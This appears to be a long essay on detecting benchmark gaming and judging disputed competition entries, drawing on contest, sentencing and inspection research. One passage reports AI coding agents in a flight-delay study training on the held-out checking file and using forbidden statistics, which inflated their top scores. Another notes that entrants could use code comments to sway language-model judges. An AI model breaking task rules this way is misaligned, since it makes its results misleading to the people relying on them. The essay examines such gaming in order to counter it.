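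Testing people who have seen neither set is a better way to compare difficulty. GSM1k (2024) is a set of newly written school mathematics problems that people solved about as often as those in the older benchmark GSM8K. Some families of language models still did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. That pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

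Testing many entrants creates another problem. If an organizer flags any drop that luck would produce 5 percent of the time, two or three of 50 honest entrants will be flagged on average. A stricter threshold protects them but misses more real cases. The number of items needed in each set to detect a true excess d is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share of items solved, z₁ is the threshold in standard errors, and z₂ is 0.84 if the organizer wants to catch four in five real cases. The table uses p = 0.8 and d = 0.05.

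| Chance of flagging an honest entrant | Average number flagged out of 50 | Excess needed with 200 items per set | Items per set to detect a 5-point excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 6.6 points | 800 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.3 points | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 12.4 points | 2,000 |

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 1,000 items per set, compared with 800 for a one-sided test. Few organizers can write that many good problems for each round, so a comparison with fresh items will usually detect only large score gaps.

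### Disguising old items

An organizer who cannot write enough new problems can disguise old ones. The SMT Competition (SMT-COMP) tests programs that decide whether a list of conditions, such as x > 3, y < 2 and x + y = 4, can all be true at once. Its problems come from a public library, so a program could look up the answers. To prevent this, the organizers run every problem through a scrambler, which removes comments and renames the variables.

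Scrambling has not always disguised the problems successfully. De Moura (2011) relayed a user's report in *smt-comp scrambler* that two original variable names were still visible in one scrambled file. More seriously, *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* (Weber, 2016) showed that the scrambler in use since 2011 did not effectively hide which problem was which. Weber proposed a stronger version and proved that identifying the original problem would then be as hard as graph isomorphism, the task of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. This proof offers limited reassurance, because existing programs solve most practical cases of graph isomorphism quickly.

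CASC reorders formulas at random, reverses equations and swaps the two sides of some logical connectives. Its stated aim is to keep systems from benefiting from how TPTP presents a problem. CASC doesn't list renaming among these changes, so a program could probably still recognize many old problems by the names in them. CASC therefore relies more on its new problems than on these changes.

Entrants also must not be able to predict the scrambling. Under its 2024 timetable, SMT-COMP froze the problem library in May, more than two weeks before the first versions of the programs were due. Entrants submitted "magic numbers" for the scrambling along with their programs, presumably so that nobody could control the scrambling alone. After the 2025 contest, SMT-COMP (2025) published the scrambled problems and the seed, so anyone can repeat the scrambling.

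Scrambling can also damage the test. In June 2015, Weber (2015, *SMT-COMP 2015*) told entrants that the scrambler could make valid problems invalid when a variable inside a formula reused a name from outside it. The correction changed the problems in ten divisions, and the organizers spent the next six days rerunning them.

A system may also do worse on scrambled problems without having stored anything, because many solvers use the order of a formula to decide what to try first. Biere and Heule's *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* describes a way to scramble logic problems by degrees. A tester can use it to check whether a solver fails after a slight reordering, which suggests the solver is sensitive to order, or only when the original becomes hard to recognize.

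### Rewording items and testing them in pairs

For a language model, the organizer can reword a question or change its names and numbers. Pairing each new version with its original makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the algebra system solves 170 of 200 original problems and 150 of their reworded versions. It solves 146 problems in both forms, 24 only in the original form and 4 only in the reworded form. Only the last two groups are informative, and z is (24 − 4) ÷ √(24 + 4), or about 3.8. With the same totals on unrelated problems, z was 2.5.

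*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire that the models might have seen in training and gave the new version to each of eight models ten times. The rewording made almost no difference. Average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by an average of 0.15 scale points. The small difference is more informative than the correlation, which would have been just as high if every model had shifted by the same large amount. But a questionnaire about opinions has no correct answers to memorize, so the result may not carry over to tests of skill.

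*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used variants to measure consistency. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four similar questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

That fall is not evidence of tuning, because all the questions were new. Some of it also follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

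Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it would mislead an organizer looking for tuning. If the organizer chose fresh items this way and compared them with old items chosen normally, those five models would score lower on the fresh items even if nobody had tuned them to the old ones.

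Google has released about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private, so testers could later check whether models do better on the public ones. A difference would be hard to detect in the leading models, because a model that scores 97 percent can gain at most 3 points, and with about 109 public and 435 private questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points.

### MineRL's disguised actions

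In the MineRL contests, agents had to find a diamond in Minecraft, which requires making a series of tools first. The organizers wanted general learning methods, so in 2019 they restricted hand-written strategies and other uses of knowledge about the game. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that this was the only rule the organizers had trouble checking. They could enforce the limits on training time and practice by counting, but a committee had to read code to find hand-written strategies, which took more hours than they had expected.

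For the 2020 competition, the organizers disguised the actions. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to translate every action into 64 numbers between −1 and 1 and back again. To craft a table, an agent had to produce the right 64 numbers, and its developers had no labels showing which numbers those were. The program translated the agent's inventory in the same way. In the second round, the organizers changed the translation and retrained each entry from scratch, so any numbers a team had worked out by hand became useless.

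*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) combined the disguise with a stricter ban on hand-coding. The 2019 rules had let entrants specify actions by hand if the choice did not depend on what was happening in the game, and the 2020 rules removed that exception. The 2021 rules, on the contest platform AIcrowd, kept both the ban and the disguise and also banned any attempt to get around the disguise. The organizers still inspected the code of the highest-scoring teams.

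Guss, Milani and colleagues write that the disguise "completely prevented" teams from reshaping the actions by hand. Teams instead used a program to group human players' actions into about 100 typical ones and had the agent choose among those. Human knowledge could still enter in other ways, because the organizers did not disguise the game's images and each milestone earned a known reward, such as 1 point for a log and 2 for planks. An agent's total therefore showed roughly which tools it had made, and several teams used it to divide the game into stages. *SEIHAI* (2021), an entrant's account, describes how people who knew Minecraft split the task into five parts, based on the order in which players need the items, and had agents learn how to do each part.

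| Scores | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of top nine, first round | 31.77 | 8.13 |
| Average of top nine, second round | 25.84 | 16.42 |
| Winner, second round | 61.61 | 72.51 |

The averages fell sharply from 2019 to 2020, but they don't show how much hand-coding had helped. Disguised actions are harder to learn even for an agent that doesn't rely on hand-coding, and one team found that training on them directly did not work. The organizers also cut the training time from six days to four and suspected that the pandemic had reduced the number of submissions.

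For the second round of 2019, the organizers changed the game's appearance and perturbed its actions. The fall in the average score between the two rounds is also misleading, because the two averages cover different teams. Six teams were in the top nine both times, and their average rose from 25.5 to 33.6. They had time to improve their methods between rounds, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new conditions. To measure generalization, an organizer should run the same unchanged systems in both settings.

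### Held-out workloads in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf tested whether methods of training neural networks generalize. Entrants submitted general training methods, and the organizers measured how long each took to reach a target accuracy on eight known tasks, or workloads. After entries closed, the organizers also tested the methods on six held-out workloads, variants of the known ones with changes such as a different mathematical function inside the network. A method that did badly on a variant lost its score on the original workload.

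*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cancelled 7 of 88 scores (8 percent) under the rules that let entrants try several settings in parallel, and 2 of 48 (4 percent) under the rules that required methods to tune themselves.

These nine failures are weak evidence of overfitting. A run counted only if it took no more than four times as long as the fastest valid run. In eight cases, the method reached the target on the variant but exceeded this limit, and in the ninth the program stopped with an error. Five of the cases involved the same variant, which required predicting the properties of molecules. The fastest method finished it in 12 percent of the allowed time, so the others had to finish within about 48 percent. The five, including the organizers' own baseline, took between 51 and 74 percent. A generalization test that depends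 on the fastest competitor's time can therefore fail a method that generalizes well.

Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping the held-out workloads. Without them, only two entries would have swapped places in the ranking. Scoring the whole contest took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each, and six of the 14 workloads were held out. People also had to design and build the held-out variants. The organizers think adding one or two ordinary workloads would be almost as useful, with less computing and labor.

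They may be right, but they acknowledge that the held-out workloads may have discouraged entrants from overfitting. If so, few entries would fail them, and the workloads would look unnecessary even though they had deterred overfitting. A compromise that would need less compute is to announce held-out workloads but run them only on the leading entries.

The effort needed to create a held-out test also depends on the task. AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* describe a test for AI agents that write small programs for graphics chips, which runs the finished programs on data sizes the agents have not seen. Changing data sizes is much easier than designing a new neural network.

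### What a gap cannot show

Suppose the algebra system's gap remains after the organizer accounts for luck and difficulty. Stored answers, automatic tuning and accidental exposure to the old problems during training could each produce a gap of that size, so the organizer can't infer from it what anyone intended.

The gap between the old and fresh scores doesn't show which technique caused it, but the organizer might find out by switching off one component at a time and running both test sets again. If removing a table of strategies lowers the old score from 85 to 76 percent and leaves the fresh score at 75, the table caused nearly all of the gap. If every component has a small effect, the panel may never find a single cause.

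A small gap between scores on old and fresh items is weak evidence that a system generalizes, because training on the type of task can raise both scores equally. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded copies of half the problems also raised scores on the other half, so that other half would have been a poor set of fresh items. Testing on fresh items also doesn't detect a system that exploits the grader, such as the CoreWars program that relied on a fixed schedule of rounds.

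### When the threshold becomes a target

An organizer might announce that it will disqualify any system with an excess of more than 5 points. This limit is a rule, even though it measures compliance with a standard, and entrants can aim just below it, as companies did with the 90 percent threshold for leases. If a system honestly solves 150 of the 200 old problems and 150 of the 200 fresh ones, its developer could add stored answers to nine more old problems, which would raise the old score by 4.5 points and keep the excess under the limit. An honest system that solves 80 percent of the problems would also exceed the limit by luck about one time in ten.

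Keeping the number secret makes it harder to aim at, but then honest entrants can't check their systems against it. The organizer could instead publish it as the point above which a panel will examine a system. Entrants could still aim to stay below it, but if an honest one exceeded it by chance, the panel would examine the system rather than disqualify it.

Ranking entrants only on fresh items avoids the need for a threshold, because stored answers to old problems earn no points. But the organizer then needs new items for every round, because entrants have already seen the previous ones. With only 200 items, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the order of the leading entrants may depend on luck.

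## Judging disputed entries and choosing sanctions

When a system does much worse on fresh items, someone still has to hear the entrant's explanation and decide what to do about the entry. Under a standard such as "techniques must generalize", the decision may depend on who makes it. Courts and government inspectors have the same problem, and researchers have measured how much decisions differ from one judge or inspector to another.

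### The same case before different judges

In a US experiment reported in 1974, 50 federal judges received identical files on convicted offenders and chose a sentence for each. For one offender, the harshest judge gave 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient gave three years. Findings like this helped persuade Congress to create sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Judges had to score the crime and the offender's record, then look up the two scores in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box gave a sentencing range with a maximum at most 25 percent above the minimum, and judges could depart from it only in limited circumstances.

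Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested whether the guidelines made judges' sentences more similar. A judge who gives long sentences may have had worse offenders, so they used 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases at random, which should give each judge in an office a similar mix over many cases. Using 77,201 cases, they estimated that the average sentences of two judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent in 1986–87 and about 11 percent in 1988–93.

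The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and in 2007 it told appeal courts to defer more to judges who departed from them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, matched more than 600,000 defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. Getting a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before the 2005 decision and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. If harshness follows a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, which makes the two studies roughly comparable:

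| Period | Status of the guidelines | Expected gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | 4.9 months |
| 1988–93 | Binding | 3.9 months |
| 2000 to the 2005 decision | Binding | About 2.9 months |
| After the 2007 decisions | Advisory, with weaker appeals | About 6.0 months |

The studies cover different courts and use different methods, so changes within each study are more reliable than comparisons between the two. In both, judges differed more from one another when they had more discretion. But the increase Yang found may be due to weaker review on appeal as much as to looser guidelines. Prosecutors may also have contributed, because the published version of Yang (2014) found signs that they chose charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case.

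Judges with discretion can become more consistent with each other. Law360 reports that in Oklahoma City, the spread between judges fell from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17, while their sentences moved further below the guideline minimums. Only six or seven judges were involved, but they seem to have settled on a shared practice that differed from the guidelines.

Comparing averages also misses some disagreement. If one judge gives two years for fraud and six for robbery, and another does the reverse, both average four years on an equal mix of cases. These studies would find no difference between them, even though every defendant's sentence would differ by four years depending on the judge.

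Asylum cases show larger differences. US law requires applicants to have a "well-founded fear" of persecution, which is a standard. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined decisions at every level of the system, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88 percent. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* points out that the merits of the cases cannot explain such a gap if a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them.

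Contest panels handle too few cases for anyone to notice a pattern like Miami's. An entrant who is assigned a strict reviewer may never learn that another reviewer would have accepted the same technique.

### Thirty-one broad standards against 500 precise rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that precise rules made decisions about nursing homes less consistent, although the sentencing studies suggest the opposite. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987. They required, for example, that homes provide a "homelike environment" and that staff respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, most of them much more specific. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable.

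They tested this by placing an experienced nurse in each of 50 Australian homes during an official inspection. The nurse and the government team of two or three inspectors could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The two sides' total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, rising to 0.96 after they compared notes. Even on "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes before conferring.

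American inspectors agreed much less often. When state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes, they agreed on only 8 percent of the 437 faults that either team cited. In a Tennessee study, a second team cited 25 percent of the regulations that the official team had cited. The best American study, in which both teams visited at the same time, found 58 percent agreement.

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the American ones count only faults. Suppose two inspectors check 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, five of them the same. They agree on only five of the 35 cited violations (14 percent), but give the same verdict on 470 of the 500 rules (94 percent). Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this objection by showing that the Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes. Training also helped the Australian raters agree, since 93 percent of the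 country's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The Australian result covers agreement within two states, and the researchers suspected that inspectors in different states judged differently.

Their explanation is still convincing, partly because they watched more than 100 inspections in the two countries. With state rules added, most American inspectors had over a thousand regulations to check. They forgot some and cited others out of habit. One team found food problems at a home that were too serious to investigate in the time it had, so it rated every dietary standard as met and left the problems for a specialist two weeks later.

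Inspectors often decided from experience that something was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. They could pick one that created a repeat violation, pick one that had almost no consequences, or cite both. So the long list of precise rules gave them more discretion. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards, list the evidence for and against each one, and explain their ratings to the home's managers.

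Sentencing judges had to use the grid in every case, but American inspectors in practice chose which rules to apply. A contest panel with 60 clauses to check and an hour per entry would probably choose among them too. It would do better with a list short enough to check in full and a form on which reviewers record their evidence for every clause, including those the entry satisfies.

### Competitors, peers and language models as judges

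MLPerf lets competitors judge each other's entries. Under the rules that MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, had published by May 2024, every organization that enters a round gets one vote on that round's review committee. Members try to agree through discussion, and if they can't, a simple majority decides between two options. Members may vote on their own entries, which MLCommons calls a "balance of interests" and defends as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. Officials who have not entered the round vote only to break a tie, and if none of them can or will, a random number generator decides.

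The committee can also exclude an entry that it considers "deceptive or not of interest to the community". Exclusion takes two-thirds of the entrants' votes, rounded up. With nine entrants, that is six votes, so an accused company needs three allies to block it. With four entrants, it needs only one ally. Parent companies and subsidiaries share a vote, but a chip maker and the server makers that sell its chips apparently vote separately.

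Competitors know the technology and have a strong incentive to find each other's tricks. They also have an incentive to object to harmless things, and MLCommons tells them not to "litigate details" to disqualify a rival. The committee may waive a fault if it changes performance by less than 2 percent in total and does not affect the ranking, provided the entrant corrects it next time.

The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, and its decisions set no precedents. If a decision should apply in future, MLCommons is supposed to write it into the rules. This helps newcomers, who can't read the old cases, but only if the rules are actually updated. Committee members will still remember what they decided. During a 2022 MLCommons discussion about late entries, one participant doubted that the clause on precedents would matter in the next round.

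SPEC also relies on peers but has less control over what gets published. It assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor. A committee reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website, but companies may publish elsewhere without review if they follow the rules. Any SPEC member can then demand the complete record of the run, which must be available within ten working days and becomes public. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and a rival learns from the record that the run used 50 chips. The rival can then advertise its own score of 999 with only 25 chips. Peer checking works when rivals have the money and expertise to do it, but most academic entrants have neither.

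Language models can read far more entries than a committee can, but the model that Shao and colleagues used to look for transcribed solutions missed about a quarter of them and wrongly flagged one honest derivation in six. Suppose a model judge with those error rates reads 1,000 entries, of which 30 break the rules. It will catch about 23 of the 30 but also flag about 162 honest entries, so only one flagged entry in eight will be a real violation. This estimate is very rough, because the false-alarm rate comes from only 12 honest cases and could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent.

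A model judge may also give a different verdict when it sees the same entry again. Even the leading models were inconsistent on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, and judging whether a technique is "general purpose" is surely harder. Organizers can test a model judge by giving it old cases several times, with names removed and the code reformatted, and counting how often the verdict changes. They can then repeat the test with a precise question, such as whether any test label reaches the training step, to see whether the model applies rules more consistently than standards.

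Entrants can also write code comments to sway the model's judgment in their favor. A model is therefore better suited to choosing which entries people should read, as OpenAI's triage bot did in Parameter Golf, than to disqualifying anyone.

### From inspection to appeal

A panel that can't read every entry should start at the top of the ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave AI coding agents a program that predicts whether flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. In the main part of the study, they ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, for 312 runs in all. The agents could train on one file of flights and check their progress on another. The final score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million further flights that no agent saw.

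In five runs, the agent added the checking file to its training data, and the resulting programs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The best program that obeyed the rules scored 0.7695. Another five programs broke a different rule by using statistics from the whole batch of flights they had to predict. These ten runs were 3 percent of the total but included the seven highest scores.

Reading the top ten programs would have caught seven of the ten violations, while reading ten at random would have caught one about a third of the time. Violations at the top of the ranking also do the most damage. Removing all ten violating runs lowered the best score a lot but barely changed the differences between the average scores of the six combinations. A panel should still read a few random entries, because one violator scored below the original program and because entrants who expect to finish in the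 middle should also expect to be checked.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic searches on every program, one for test labels that reached the training step and one for forbidden statistics. They then read every hit and cleared seven across the whole study. Four of the seven were search tool errors. In one borderline case, the agent had used the checking file's flights, but not their labels, to set the weight of each training example. They allowed this and, as with every hit, published their reason.

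They considered flagging any run whose score on the checking file was more than 0.03 above its final score. This simpler check would have done worse, excluding two honest runs and missing two that had trained on the checking file. Training on that file had also improved the final scores, because the file contained flights from the same year.

Those five programs also did well on flights from the following year, so the extra data had probably made them better at the task. Using it broke a rule but was not clearly test-specific optimization. The organizer should still exclude the five programs, because the other runs did not use the extra data and the comparison would be unfair. The panel should give that as its reason and not accuse anyone of fitting a system to the test.

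After choosing an entry to examine, the panel should send the entrant the suspected violation, the clause concerned and the evidence. MLPerf handles objections quickly. Competitors file them by the end of the first week after submission. Entrants reply on the following Monday, and the committee decides the easy cases on Tuesday. For the difficult ones, it asks for more information by Wednesday and decides on Thursday. Entrants then have until the Wednesday of the third week to submit final code or withdraw, and MLCommons publishes the results a week later. Because the committee settles disputes before publication, nobody has to take back a prize or correct a press release.

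Panel members should write down their verdicts separately before discussing them, as the nurses and inspectors did in Australia. About half of the disagreements in that study arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted a standard differently. Sharing the evidence can settle disagreements about facts. If members still disagree about what "general purpose" means, the clause probably needs another example.

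In its written decision, the panel should identify the technique, explain why it breaks the clause and describe a similar technique that it would allow. SPEC's note on the marked Intel results did not describe a similar technique that would be allowed.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals for asylum cases, and they reject quotas for how many applications a judge may grant. Yang's findings also suggest that appeals matter, since judges differed most after the Supreme Court had weakened appellate review. A contest can provide independent appeals at little expense by asking two outside researchers to hear any appeal within a week. The researchers should check whether the panel had the facts right and treated similar entries alike, and the organizer should withhold the prize until they finish.

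### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In 2020 Facebook and several partners held the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle, with a first prize of $500,000 for the program that best distinguished manipulated videos from real ones. The team with the best final score, All Faces Are Real, lost first place because it had added material from YouTube videos to its training data, although the videos' licence allowed reuse, including commercial use.

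The organizers decided that the team needed permission from the people who appeared in a video as well as a licence from whoever uploaded it. The team could not provide that permission. It argued that its data met the conditions on external data, and that it had understood the clause about permission from individuals to cover the documentation winners had to supply, not the training data.

The organizers had a serious privacy reason for their decision. They had hired consenting actors for the contest's own videos, and a company giving a prize for face analysis would not want to reward the use of strangers' faces without permission. But the extra videos had not made the score a less accurate measure of how well the program detected deepfakes.

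If the clause could reasonably be read either way, the organizers should have settled its meaning before the deadline. They could have required entrants to declare external data a month earlier and ruled on each source then. The team would have had time to retrain without the videos, and entrants who had avoided such videos because they read the clause strictly would have learned whether they could use them. Once the contest was over, any decision was bound to be unfair to someone. Even keeping the team in first place would have penalized the more cautious entrants.

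### Correction, annotation, removal and bans

| Sanction | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The entrant disclosed the technique and can remove it | Entrants may try a doubtful technique first and correct it only if caught |
| Annotation | Results stay in a public database for years | Readers may see the score without the note |
| Removal | The score would mislead readers or decide a prize | The entrant may lose legitimate work too |
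| Ban | The entrant deceived the organizer | It has little effect on someone who enters once |

Correction does the least harm when the fault is an honest mistake. SPEC can require a tester to make an optimization more general or to run the test again. An organizer can discourage abuse by allowing corrections only for techniques that entrants described when they submitted. Otherwise, an entrant loses nothing by including an undisclosed trick and correcting it only if someone notices.

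Annotating a result keeps it on the record, which matters if buyers or researchers have already relied on it. SPEC's *Non-Compliant Results* page lists withdrawn graphics scores and puts an asterisk beside those that the submitter reported voluntarily. IBM and Compaq both have asterisks from 2002. The asterisk is easy for SPEC to add and gives companies some reason to report their own mistakes. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes an unreviewed score to disclose that it is unverified. But a note doesn't help when there is only one prize, because the organizer has to decide whether the entry won.

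An organizer should remove a score that would mislead readers, even if the entrant meant no harm, but where possible it should remove only the offending component. In the flight study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected a run in which an agent had trained on the wrong file, and ranked the others. They did not try to judge what the agent "intended", which nobody could say. If a person submits an agent's work, the panel can ask whether that person checked it, but a first careless mistake hardly justifies a ban.

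Bans are best kept for deception, such as the hidden answers in the PetFinder contest or the Baidu team's extra accounts. A severe penalty is easier to defend when entrants have expressly accepted a precise rule. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because 506 reviewers had broken rules on using language models. These "reciprocal" reviewers, who review in return for having papers considered, had explicitly agreed to the rules, so they could hardly claim surprise. However, any co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their papers.

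In practice, a larger penalty may not make up for a low chance of being caught, although it could in the earlier deterrence calculation. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 nursing homes and compared their answers with the homes' compliance. They found partial support for the idea that executives who expected inspectors to detect violations complied more, but none for the idea that more certain or more severe punishment made a difference. The regulators had only a narrow range of penalties, so a severe one might still have worked. Even so, an organizer with time to spare would probably deter more cheating by inspecting another ten entries than by drafting a longer ban.

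### Decisions about past entries

A late decision is not always unfairly retroactive. When Kaggle disqualified the PetFinder winners months after the contest, it applied a prohibition they must have known about when they disguised the stolen answers. Their concealment caused the delay, and the organizer had no reason to let the result stand.

The case is harder when a panel interprets a vague clause for the first time. In Parameter Golf, some entrants had built on hashed caches before OpenAI ruled that these did not produce valid probabilities. OpenAI could not leave those scores in the ranking, because they were wrong and would have beaten valid entries. But an entrant who had described the method openly and had no earlier ruling to consult did not deserve a penalty. An organizer in this position should remove the score without calling it cheating, publish the ruling at once and give affected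 entrants time to submit something else. If the contest has two weeks left, extending it by a week for everyone may be fairer than keeping the deadline.

Organizers should normally apply a new prohibition only to later entries. SPEC judges a result by the rules posted on the date of the test and announces a transition period for substantial changes. It also reserves the right to remove a benchmark, recalculate old results under a new metric or require new tests, so that an old loophole doesn't keep distorting comparisons. Recalculating every score in the same way is easier to justify than disqualifying one entrant under a rule that didn't exist at the time.

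Prizes are harder to recalculate. Suppose an entrant wins $10,000 with a technique the conditions allowed, and the organizer later decides that it exploits the grader. Taking the money back would punish the entrant for the organizer's drafting mistake. The organizer can let the entrant keep the prize, mark the score so nobody takes it as a measure of ability, and forbid the technique in the next round. If the runner-up asked about the technique and was told not to use it, the organizer should pay the runner-up as well.

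## Combining rules and a standard in one rulebook

A rulebook with both precise bans and a general standard can allow something under one and forbid it under the other. For example, a limit of two submissions a week lets an entrant submit 104 systems in a year and keep the best, but a standard against test-specific optimization arguably forbids this. The organizer should decide beforehand which clause prevails.

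### Which clause prevails

SPEC combines specific rules with a general philosophy in its CPU 2017 rules. Under rule 1.9, a specific rule "normally" takes priority when it conflicts with the philosophy, which includes the requirement that methods help programs outside the benchmarks. SPEC relies on the philosophy to decide cases where the specific rules contradict each other, are unclear, do not cover the case, or have become obsolete.

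This order protects testers who rely on an explicit permission. SPEC allows feedback-directed optimization for its peak scores, in which the compiler runs a program on practice data, records which parts are busiest, and uses that record to compile the program again. Because a specific rule allows this, testers can do it even if a rival complains that it fits the compiled program too closely to the benchmark. But no specific rule covers a compiler that recognizes a benchmark by its loops, so the philosophy still applies to it.

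It can be hard to tell whether a rule permits something or just doesn't address it. A limit of two submissions a week might permit 104 a year, or it might not address yearly totals. If it does permit 104, the organizer has to accept that many until the next edition. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by stating permissions explicitly ("entrants may make up to 20 submissions in all").

CASC, by contrast, calls its rules "absolute" but lets the competition panel make exceptions, disqualify entrants for unfairness and adjust the rules in case of misuse. The rules are therefore absolute only for entrants. The catch-all clause reads, in full, "No cheating is allowed." A CASC-style panel could excuse the entrant whose corrupt file used up a weekly submission, and could reject the entrant with 104 systems. Under SPEC's order, a clear limit would normally decide both cases, arguably badly.

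A catch-all clause like CASC's protects against tricks that nobody foresaw, such as a program that slows down its rivals on a shared computer. It works less well in borderline cases, because "cheating" means whatever the panel decides is unfair. An entrant who has obeyed every specific rule could still be found to have cheated. MLCommons reduces this risk by requiring two-thirds of the entrants to agree before its committee departs from the rules. As with anti-abuse rules in tax, a catch-all clause is also easier to accept if someone other than the accuser applies it.

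SPEC's order seems better for most contests, because an organizer can fix a gap in the rules in the next edition but can't give an honest entrant back a year of work. The organizer can then limit the catch-all clause to cancelling scores, unless the entrant concealed something.

### A meter that entrants could avoid

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on the platform AIcrowd, shows how the wording of a general clause can improve. Its sponsor, the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained the project in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The ARC-AGI puzzles, discussed below, belong to a different organization. Entrants write programs that estimate the average outputs of randomly generated neural networks, and the most accurate estimate for a fixed amount of computation wins.

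A program called Flopscope counts the arithmetic operations. In Phase 1, each network had a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ of them. Entrants could also run code that Flopscope could not count, and paid for it by the second:

cost = counted operations + 10¹¹ × seconds of uncounted time

In the forum post *Recommendation*, an entrant argued that this rate was too low, because modern chips can do several times 10¹¹ operations a second. On a chip that does 5 × 10¹¹, an entrant who used the whole budget on uncounted time would get five times as much computation as the budget was meant to allow. The entrant also said that in top entries, counted operations made up less than a thousandth of the budget used. The contest had expressly permitted such code, so entrants who used it had broken no rule.

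An entrant then asked whether Phase 1 entries with small accounting optimizations would pass the checks. According to the reply in *How exactly is phase 1 submission validation going to work?*, ARC expected to accept optimizations unless they were "intentionally designed to circumvent" the metering or used more than 10¹¹ unmetered operations a second. People would check the entries, and ARC would make the final decision.

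The numerical limit is well chosen because it equals the rate charged, so anyone below it has been charged for at least as many operations as they ran. The part about intention is harder to apply. Someone who moved work into uncounted code to reduce their charge had, in a sense, designed the program to avoid the count, but the rules expressly allowed the move. The limit could also disqualify entrants who relied on that permission and ran fast code.

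The organizers rewrote the clause for Phase 2. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* requires all computation to go through Flopscope. It lists prohibited ways of doing computation that Flopscope does not count, such as compiled code and parallel threads, and adds that "any other mechanism having that effect is equally prohibited". This is still a catch-all clause, but entrants can test a new idea against it without guessing what anyone would consider fair, and the panel doesn't have to prove what entrants intended.

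The new rules allow 0.4 seconds of uncounted time per network for bookkeeping, but AIcrowd warns that "meaningful computation" in that time still breaks the rules. The ban on compiled code makes this allowance much harder to exploit. In 0.4 seconds, compiled code running at 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second could do uncounted work equal to about 9 percent of the new budget, while plain Python, at perhaps 10⁸ operations a second, could do less than 0.01 percent.

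The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also uses judgment to award prizes. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that ARC judges to most improve understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and careful performance optimization. A vague standard does less harm here than in a ban, because an entrant who misjudges it loses only the chance of an extra prize.

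### Making the boundary easier to find

With safe harbours, entrants know what they can do without asking. In Phase 2 of the ARC contest, entrants may include data files, even lookup tables. Most contests could not safely allow this, but stored answers are of little use here. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether entrants could overfit to the 50 public networks, and an organizer replied that prizes would depend entirely on newly generated ones. ARC, the sponsor, reserves the right to reject a file that it considers "not genuinely data", since someone could otherwise hide a program in one.

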